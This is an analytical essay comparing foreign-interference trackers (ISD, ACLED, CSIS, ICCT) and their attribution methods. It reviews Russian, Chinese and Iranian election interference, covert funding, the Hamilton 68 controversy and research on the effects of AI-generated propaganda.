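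ACLED uses the lowest standard of proof of the four, but it excludes events that sources clearly attribute to Russia. In principle, firm evidence against Russia removes an event from ACLED's suspected cases and makes it eligible for ISD's tracker, so ACLED's 190 incidents are not a longer version of ISD's list.

Requiring more sources doesn't guarantee better evidence. CSIS requires three, yet it includes damage to Baltic Sea cables by ships dragging their anchors. Two months later, ACLED wrote that none of the investigations under way had proved ill intent. CSIS also discusses a 2024 explosion at a BAE Systems weapons plant in Wales among the attacks, though it notes that the company's own investigation found no evidence of sabotage.

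Sources can also agree and be wrong. After explosions wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in September 2022, European officials suspected Russia. A year later, evidence emerged that the explosions may have been a Ukrainian operation. Two or three officials who shared the original suspicion would have satisfied a rule requiring that number of sources.

Despite these differences, ISD, ACLED and CSIS all find many more attacks in 2024 or later than in 2022. CSIS's count rises from three to 34, and more than half of ACLED's incidents took place in 2024. The increase is probably real, but its size is uncertain. A rise from two incidents in 2022 to 60 is less than thirtyfold on an annual basis, because the 60 cover more than two and a half years, or about 23 a year. Adding just two more incidents from 2022 would also cut the apparent increase in half.

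The databases agree less about which countries Russia attacks most.

| Country | ISD, 2024 to July 2026 | ICCT, February 2022 to February 2026 | ACLED, January 2022 to April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 13 | 31 | 16 |
| Germany | 11 | 15 | 39 |
| France | 7 | 20 | 13 |

Poland ranks first in both ISD's and ICCT's data. ICCT has France second, with Germany and Lithuania tied behind it, while ISD has Germany second and France behind Lithuania. The difference is partly because ISD's country figures begin in 2024. They therefore exclude the blue Stars of David that appeared around Paris in October 2023, which investigators traced to a Moldovan couple working for a Russia-linked businessman.

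Part of the difference between the databases may also come from how they divide campaigns. French authorities linked a group of Serbians to Russia after a series of provocations, including green paint on Jewish sites and pig heads outside mosques. One editor could record that as a single campaign and another as several incidents. Germany ranks first in ACLED's data partly because of repeated drone sightings over its ports, energy sites and military bases.

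### Unreported incidents and late attribution

ISD acknowledges that it has almost certainly missed incidents, especially hacking and information operations, many of which go unreported. Companies and government agencies have many reasons not to admit being hacked. CSIS considers this problem so serious for both kinds of activity that it calls a comprehensive public database "virtually impossible". ISD includes these operations anyway, which is useful for studying methods. But its totals for them are much less informative than its totals for physical attacks, because an event like a warehouse fire is difficult to hide even if its cause remains unknown.

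Governments also differ in what they disclose. Some European leaders avoid blaming Moscow because they fear escalation, according to CSIS. Germany recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 alone, but ICCT could attribute only 15 German incidents to Russia in four years. ICCT explains that the authorities rarely identify the perpetrators. Even when they do, they often can't trace the incident any further, since about 95% of the 172 perpetrators in ICCT's data had no formal ties to Russian intelligence, and many of the youngest didn't know who was paying them.

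A high count for Poland could therefore mean that Russia attacks it more often, that Polish investigators solve and publicize more cases, or both. ICCT argues that support for Ukraine is the most important factor in Russia's choice of targets. But it found surprisingly few incidents in Scandinavia, which has supported Ukraine generously, and suggests that Russia may have subcontracted operations there to Iran.

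A simpler explanation, based on ACLED's figures, is that the Nordic countries may have had plenty of suspicious incidents that nobody managed to attribute to Russia. ACLED lists 19 suspected incidents in Norway, 17 in Finland and 10 in Sweden. Many were sightings of unidentified drones, but at least seven were attempts to tamper with Finnish water installations in May and June 2024.

Attribution often comes late, and many cases become public only when an investigation ends. Of the 41 cases that ICCT added in February 2026, 29 had taken place before the second half of 2025, and 20 of those dated from 2024. Its earlier list had 110 cases, so these 29 added about a quarter to the count for a period its researchers had already studied. The most recent year in any of these databases is therefore likely to be incomplete, and an apparent decline may disappear as police and courts complete their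 work.

Another risk is blaming Russia too often. Shortly before the 2024 Paris Olympics, arsonists burned cables on railway lines around the city. Far-left groups claimed responsibility, but French authorities did not rule out Russian involvement. ACLED warns that investigators may look for "a non-existent Russian footprint". Once officials expect sabotage, they may accept weaker evidence of Russian involvement than they would have before.

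### The limits to three states and to certain targets

ISD acknowledges that countries other than Russia, China and Iran interfere abroad and that target countries disagree about which states threaten them. It plans to add more states but doesn't explain why it chose these three. ASD had a reason to start with Russia, since it was formed in response to the 2016 election, and it always intended to add other authoritarian governments.

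The tracker's limit to three governments excludes some important events. In 2021 and 2022, the government of Belarus sent thousands of migrants to the borders of Latvia, Lithuania and Poland. ISD could include that only by treating Belarus as a proxy for Russia. If Ukraine did attack Nord Stream, the tracker would have no entry for one of the largest acts of sabotage in recent European history. Researchers can use the data to compare what sources have attributed to the three governments, but not to estimate those governments' share of all foreign interference.

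ISD excludes Ukraine "for the time being" because it finds wartime incidents there too hard to document. ACLED includes Ukraine in its count of suspected Russian activity, so a limited record is possible, but separating sabotage from ordinary warfare would require many more judgments than in Poland or Germany. ISD plans to add Australia and New Zealand, where incidents will be easier to document. ASD had noted that China was particularly active in the Asia-Pacific region, so adding these countries may increase China's share of the data even if its behavior does not change.

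### Hamilton 68

The worst damage to ASD's reputation came from Hamilton 68, a public dashboard separate from the Tracker. ASD launched it in August 2017. It followed about 600 Twitter accounts that ASD linked to Russian influence efforts and showed the topics they were promoting. ASD did not publish the list. Its founders said Russia would shut the accounts down if it knew which ones they were, and ASD also wanted to avoid arguments over each account.

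Journalists often treated the dashboard as a direct measure of Russian propaganda. In January 2018, it showed that the accounts it tracked were promoting #ReleaseTheMemo, a campaign to publish a Republican memo about the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump adviser. Many outlets reported this as Russian amplification, and two leading Democrats in Congress asked Facebook and Twitter to investigate. That year, critics including the journalists Glenn Greenwald and Matt Taibbi objected that the list of accounts was secret.

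In January 2023, Taibbi published internal Twitter documents about the dashboard. Yoel Roth, then a senior Twitter official, had worked out which accounts the dashboard followed and found that only 36 of 644 were registered in Russia. He concluded that ASD was wrongly presenting genuine users as Russian tools. ASD replied that it had always said Russia did not control every account on the list. It also said the media had persistently misunderstood the dashboard.

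Roth's figure doesn't show how many of the accounts worked for Russia, because Russian operatives could register accounts elsewhere, and the Internet Research Agency's staff had posed as Americans. ASD's reply is also accurate, as its staff had warned in 2018 that the results needed careful interpretation. But the list mixed Russian accounts with people who merely shared similar material, and outsiders couldn't tell them apart, so a journalist could not know whether a popular hashtag reflected Moscow's efforts or the opinions of ordinary conservatives. ASD could have prevented much of the misunderstanding by publishing the list, as it did with Hamilton 2.0 in 2019.

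The tracker's published entries link to their sources, so the charge of secrecy does not apply to them. Anyone who doubts that Russia paid for the German car sabotage can read the reports and judge them. A wrong entry also affects only one incident, whereas a badly chosen list of accounts distorted everything on the dashboard.

Some of the other criticism of Hamilton 68 does apply to the tracker. ISD's definition of a proxy includes groups in "material alignment" with a government, and an editor who applied it loosely could repeat Hamilton 68's mistake of treating people who agree with Moscow as people who work for it. Journalists can also quote the tracker's totals without ISD's warnings, as they quoted the dashboard without ASD's. And ISD doesn't publish the candidates that its software and editors reject, so outsiders can't check whether it applies its tests evenly to all three states.

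The tracker seems to have received far less outside scrutiny than Hamilton 68, and academic studies that test its data are hard to find. It is listed in a directory of organizations and tools that accompanies the DISARM Framework, a shared system for describing disinformation campaigns. The entry, *Authoritarian Interference Tracker (Alliance for Securing Democracy)*, gives the tracker's primary role as "investigations", which is misleading because the database collects other people's findings. A useful test would be to take a random sample of the tracker's incidents, read the linked reports, and count how often two sources reached the attribution independently.

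## What the tracker and related reports found, especially about elections

Russia accounts for at least 188 of the incidents since 2022 in the data ISD released in July 2026, almost two-thirds of the total. Savoia and Sikora rank Russia first in every category.

Iran's total of 57 has grown quickly. ISD recorded 18 Iranian incidents in the first half of 2026, nearly a third of all those since 2022, and Savoia and Sikora connect them to the fighting between Iran and the United States. Much of the increase may come from one Iranian proxy, Harakat Ashab al-Yamin al-Islamiya, which carried out more than a dozen arson attacks in seven countries in 2026, mostly against Jewish communities and American institutions. These attacks make up most of the 18 incidents if ISD listed each fire separately.

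### Energy and water

ISD has recorded 15 cyber incidents that disrupted energy or water since 2022, 10 of them since the start of 2025. The attack on the Danish waterworks is one of the few known to have caused physical damage, though most affected homes lost water for only an hour, Urbancik reported.

Denmark took about a year to blame Russia in public. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service wrote in *Russia is responsible for destructive and disruptive cyber-attacks against Denmark* (2025) that Z-Pentest "has links to the Russian state". Savoia and Sikora make the stronger claim that Russian military intelligence founded and directed the group. The agency also blamed a second group, NoName057(16), for flooding Danish websites with traffic before the local elections of November 2025. It thought Russia was using the elections to attract attention, a much more modest aim than changing the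 result.

Savoia and Sikora acknowledge that most intrusions into such systems have done little damage. Their most alarming examples involve potential harm, such as attacks on Swedish and Polish energy systems in 2025 that could have cut off heat to hundreds of thousands of people. With only 15 cases, it is hard to tell whether the rise since 2025 partly reflects a greater willingness to disclose attacks.

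### China in 2021 and 2026

When the Alliance for Securing Democracy added China to the tracker in 2021, it filed 94 of the 165 incidents under civil society subversion, 41 under information manipulation and 20 under malign finance. Many incidents must have carried more than one tag, because adding the 67 cases of economic coercion that Cooper counted later that year would bring the total well past 165.

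Civil society subversion was a broad category. ASD's examples included press reports that Credit Suisse and UBS had screened clients for ties to Hong Kong's democracy movement after Beijing imposed a national security law there in 2020. ASD also included Confucius Institutes, Chinese-funded language centers that reportedly steered discussion in several countries away from subjects Beijing dislikes.

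ASD found that China mostly funded mainstream parties of the center-left and center-right, while Russian money tended to go to the political extremes. ASD explained this by saying that Beijing backs people who are in government or likely to get there. This is plausible, but 20 cases is a small sample, and some of ASD's examples did not involve parties. One was the Trudeau Foundation, a Canadian charity. Another was a $2 billion railway project in Hungary. A Chinese state bank financed about 85% of it after a close ally of Viktor Orbán, then prime minister, had won part of the construction work.

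ASD's 2021 count of 165 Chinese incidents covered about 15 years, while ISD's 2026 count of 49 covers a little over four and a half. Both work out at roughly 11 incidents a year, so the lower total does not show a decline. ISD has also dropped economic coercion, excludes most espionage and requires two sources, so its count would probably be higher under ASD's rules.

Seventeen of the newer incidents are cases of transnational repression, meaning pressure on critics and diaspora communities abroad. In late 2022, the campaign group Safeguard Defenders revealed that China's Ministry of Public Security had been running more than 100 unauthorized police stations around the world. In 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored campaign spread sexually explicit AI-generated videos or images of a YouTuber in Canada who comments on Chinese politics. Chinese operatives also tried to hinder the election campaigns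 of several Canadian politicians they saw as critics.

### Covert money in elections

In March 2024, authorities in several European countries exposed a Russian-backed network built around a website called Voice of Europe. According to *Democracy in the Crosshairs* (Ntousas and Salvo, 2024), the network reportedly used the site to pay politicians, including members of the European Parliament, to spread pro-Kremlin views on Ukraine before that June's European elections. In September 2024, the US Justice Department alleged in an indictment that employees of Russian state media had sent nearly $10 million to an American company that produced online content. Because this money went to people with an audience rather than to a party or candidate, rules on campaign donations would have done little to stop it.

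Rudolph and Morley (2020) searched public reporting in 16 languages for ASD's report *Covert Foreign Money* and found more than 100 cases of covert foreign funding in 33 countries over a decade, worth over $300 million in total. A typical case involved about $1 million for a favored party, while influence in a major national election cost $3 million to $15 million. The United States was the most frequent target, with more than 25 cases, and Russian activity in Europe made up about half of the total.

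They concluded that legal loopholes had enabled about 83% of the activity, and sorted these into seven groups:

- Narrow definitions of a donation, which can leave out favorable loans, luxury trips and damaging information about an opponent.
- The lack of any duty on campaigns to report offers of help from foreign powers.
- Anonymous shell companies and local subsidiaries of foreign firms, which can donate as if they were domestic.
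- Nonprofits that can spend on politics without naming their donors. Russia secretly funded a Dutch think tank that campaigned against a trade agreement between the EU and Ukraine.
- Online political ads, which face looser disclosure rules than ads in print or on television.
- News sites that do not have to reveal who pays for them.
- Cryptocurrency and small donations, which can hide a donor's identity. Here the authors mostly describe a risk, such as software that makes thousands of donations in stolen names.

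If ISD's editors read "illicit" in their definition of malign finance to mean illegal, most of this activity might not qualify for the tracker.

Rudolph and Morley also reported that cases rose from two or three a year before 2014 to 15 to 30 a year from 2016. They were confident that the increase was real because of detailed reporting that Putin and Xi had approved new influence campaigns in those years. That reporting supports an increase but doesn't show how large it was. Journalists also started looking much harder for Russian money after the 2016 election, and a search of public reporting would pick up the additional cases they found.

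Ntousas and Salvo cite a similar sum from the State Department, which alleged that Russia alone had covertly spent over $300 million on foreign politics since 2014. They date the allegation to 2023, but it came out in September 2022. The two figures cover different countries and years, so their similarity is a coincidence and does not confirm either one.

### Moldova

Both totals look small next to recent estimates for Moldova, a country of fewer than three million people. In the fall of 2024, it held a presidential election and a referendum on adding the goal of EU membership to its constitution. Prime Minister Dorin Recean said the Kremlin's agents spent about €200 million on a mass vote-buying campaign, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia spends nearly $220 million to rig Moldova's election, EU referendum*. Moldovan police said Ilan Shor, a fugitive pro-Russian oligarch, and his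 associates led the campaign.

If Recean was right, Russia spent nearly three-quarters as much in Moldova in one year as the total Rudolph and Morley found for 33 countries over ten years. PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute, gives a much lower figure of $39 million. Recean's estimate may include propaganda, protests and the cost of running the network, though he described it as money for buying votes. Even PISM's figure is more than double the top of Rudolph and Morley's range for a major national election.

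The operation involved more than bribes. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia interferes in 2024 Moldovan election* describes suspects who trained outside Moscow and took money to commit vandalism and stage violent protests. It also quotes Moldova's national security adviser, who accused the Kremlin of creating "clone parties", some of them posing as pro-European. ASD recorded all of this as one entry. That entry counts the same in the overall total as its entry on Russian information operations before the 2022 US midterms, which consisted mainly of social media accounts posing as angry American voters.

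The pro-European side won all three votes. The referendum passed with 50.35% of the vote, President Maia Sandu won reelection with about 55%, and her party won more than half the vote in the parliamentary election of September 2025. Gooch's *From Moldova to the UK* reports that the Russian-aligned bloc got less than 25% and that Moscow denied interfering. The Foreign Policy Centre's *A Vote at the Fault Line of Europe* (2026) warns against explaining the 2025 campaign by online propaganda alone, because Russia also relied on proxy candidates, covert money and Moldova's long-running argument over neutrality.

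### Hacked documents

In 2024, Iran tried to hack and leak campaign documents, as Russia had in 2016. Politico and the New York Times each received an anonymous email with internal documents from Donald Trump's campaign, including research on JD Vance as a possible running mate. The campaign blamed Iran, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence later agreed, adding that Iranian operatives had sought access to people close to both parties' campaigns.

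Neither newspaper published the documents, so although the hack succeeded, the leak largely failed. Ntousas and Salvo praise the editors for this. A leak of this kind depends on someone with a large audience agreeing to pass the material on, so newsrooms can do more to limit the damage than they can with sabotage or vote buying. They also face an awkward decision if stolen documents contain something the public ought to know.

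Savoia and Sikora list two other Iranian operations around the same election: a plot to hire someone to kill Trump and a network of fake websites aimed at different groups of voters.

### Fabricated news and AI

Fake websites are cheap and reusable. Ntousas and Salvo describe invented local outlets such as the "San Francisco Telegraph", which mixed articles from the Russian broadcaster RT with ordinary local news and credited them to reporters who did not exist.

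Armenia faced particularly heavy interference before its parliamentary election on June 7, 2026. ISD analysts Bodnar and N. (2026), in *All operations on Armenia*, found several Russian operations targeting the country, mainly to undermine Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan. One was Storm-1516, which Microsoft considers a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency. The DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examines 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia since spring 2025, which spread invented stories ranging from assassinations to marriage scandals. *Noise without effect* (2026), by the research group CheckFirst, found 56 Storm-1516 web domains used against Pashinyan and 17 domains that had hosted fake news sites aimed at French municipal elections.

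In Germany, ISD analyzed around 250 posts by Matryoshka, another Russian operation, which impersonates news media. The posts were about the 2026 state elections and attacked every party except the AfD and BSW, the two that oppose sanctions on Russia. This pattern is evidence of what the operators wanted, but not of how many Germans saw or believed the posts.

Much of this work now involves AI. In February 2024, ASD published its AI Election Security Handbook for American election officials, many of whom were new to the subject. The handbook explained where AI might make elections vulnerable and how officials could prepare. The best-known American example at the time was a New Hampshire robocall that imitated President Biden's voice, and it came from a domestic political consultant, not a foreign government.

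By 2026, foreign operators were routinely using AI to produce their material. In a letter to the Justice Department and the federal cybersecurity agency, Representative Deborah Ross described Russia's targeted use of AI in Moldova and Armenia (Ross, 2026). *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence* (Tisler, 2026) draws on threat reports from technology companies and independent monitors. These reports show only a small part of such operations. Companies can see how people misuse their own products, but they will miss an operator who runs an open model on private computers.

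*Generative propaganda* (Wack and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurement of what AI adds, comparing a propaganda site with ties to Russia before and after it adopted AI tools. The tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones. Today's models are far more capable than the ones the site used, so the result may understate what operators can do now.

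### The 2026 US midterms

Two weeks before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, the senior Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees told reporters about a classified assessment. They said Russia was trying to harm their party and weaken confidence in the vote, according to *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026). China, Iran and North Korea were also running influence efforts. The assessment found no country trying to hack election infrastructure or alter votes. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the Chinese efforts as more targeted than the Russian ones.

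Both lawmakers belong to the party that Russia was reportedly attacking, and outsiders cannot read the assessment. But their description matches ASD's entry on the 2022 midterms, in which Russian accounts also attacked Democrats and American support for Ukraine.

The federal government has reduced its work on foreign interference. In October 2024, Ntousas and Salvo praised the government for being better organized than in 2016 or 2020 and for having a dedicated intelligence center for foreign influence. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) reports that the administration has since dismantled the centers that tracked foreign influence. DiMolfetta's *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (2026) reports that states say they now get less help.

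These cuts may also affect the tracker, because American agencies used to supply many of the attributions it depends on. If the tracker records fewer US incidents after 2025, that could be because fewer officials were looking for them.

### The five trends in *Democracy in the Crosshairs*

Ntousas and Salvo wrote *Democracy in the Crosshairs* for ASD a month before the 2024 presidential election. They use five trends to argue that foreign interference has become more common, more varied and harder to counter since 2016. They rely heavily on selected cases for all five, but they have more data for some than for others.

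| Trend | Main figures offered | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Russia and China are more aggressive and more aligned | Counts of posts by state-linked accounts about Ukraine | The posts measure messaging, and the evidence of aggression comes from cases |
| More governments and domestic actors interfere | 81 countries with political manipulation on social media in 2020 | A single year cannot show growth, and the figure is not limited to foreign targets |
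| New technology makes interference easier | Hundreds of web domains that republished RT articles; over 100 cyber operations in the tracker | The claims about AI rest on cases |
| More authoritarian money is entering democracies than ever | The totals from *Covert Foreign Money* | The data end in 2019 |
| Destabilizing societies is a key aim | Over 200 examples of civil society subversion in the tracker | A count of incidents cannot establish a motive |

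The trend on money has the best data, but not for the years after 2019, which the claim of "more than ever" depends on. The claim that Russia and China are aligned has the weakest support. Ntousas and Salvo concede that deliberate cooperation between the two countries on interference "remains a topic of speculation", and they mostly show that Chinese officials and state media repeated Russian language about the war.

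Some of the figures also lack a needed comparison. Posts by Russian-linked accounts that mentioned both energy and Ukraine rose by 267% from the first six months of the war to the next six. Energy prices were major news in Europe that winter, so accounts with no connection to Moscow probably posted more about them too.

### What interference changes

Ntousas and Salvo are more cautious about the effects of interference than their title suggests. They write that Russia's early messaging on Ukraine had little impact in the West, and that its attempts to exploit the 2023 riots in France were probably not very successful. The best evidence they cite that interference affected an election result comes from Canada, where a public inquiry found a "reasonable possibility" that one Conservative candidate lost a seat in 2021 because of Chinese interference.

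Eady and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US election*, linked surveys of about 1,500 Americans to the posts that could have appeared in their Twitter feeds. Only 1% of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure to Russian propaganda, and most of the exposure was among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote against Clinton. Posts from American politicians and news media far outnumbered the Russian posts. The study found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

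This is good evidence against the idea that Russian tweets swung the election. It doesn't cover Facebook, or the hacked emails, which reached the public through ordinary news coverage.

Propaganda can persuade people who read it. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) showed Americans articles based on real covert campaigns. About 24% of those who read no article agreed with its main claim, compared with 47% of those who read the original propaganda and 44% of those who read a version by GPT-3, an AI model from 2020. The two studies are reasonably consistent, because everyone in an experiment reads the article, whereas in real life most people never come across it and those who do often already agree with it.

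Vote-buying differs because it reaches the voter directly. It did not change enough votes in Moldova to alter the outcome, but it may have changed some. Nobody can know how many, because nobody can observe the same election without the bribes. The two sides in the referendum were 0.7 percentage points apart, so even a small effect could have come close to deciding it.

Many researchers reply that votes are the wrong thing to measure, because interference can damage trust even when it changes no result. Eady and colleagues make this point themselves. PISM expected Russia to attack the legitimacy of Moldova's votes after losing them, and RUSI's *Armenia’s Election* (2026) argues that the Kremlin is pursuing a long-term strategy after Pashinyan's victory, with a focus on his weakened mandate. This argument has some merit, but it can become impossible to refute if Moscow is said to gain whether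 its candidate wins or loses. Testing it requires measuring trust before and after an operation.

*Public Opinion and Foreign Electoral Intervention* (Tomz and Weeks 2020) reports experiments in which Americans were more likely to lose faith in democracy after learning that a foreign power had sided with the opposing party than after learning that it had helped their own. Learning about the interference caused the damage, whether or not the interference had worked. Publishing a database of such incidents could therefore also reduce faith in democracy, although keeping them secret would leave voters and officials unable to respond.

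Politicians can also do this damage with accusations alone. In July 2026, President Trump warned in a televised address that American elections were vulnerable to foreign attack and alleged that China had tried to influence the 2020 vote. He offered no evidence that anyone had disrupted an election, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* (2026). CBS News' *Top intel Democrats say they've "war-gamed" how to react* (2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers prepared in case he cited foreign interference to reject the midterm results. A list of real influence operations could lend such a claim some credibility, even if none of the operations had tampered with ballots.
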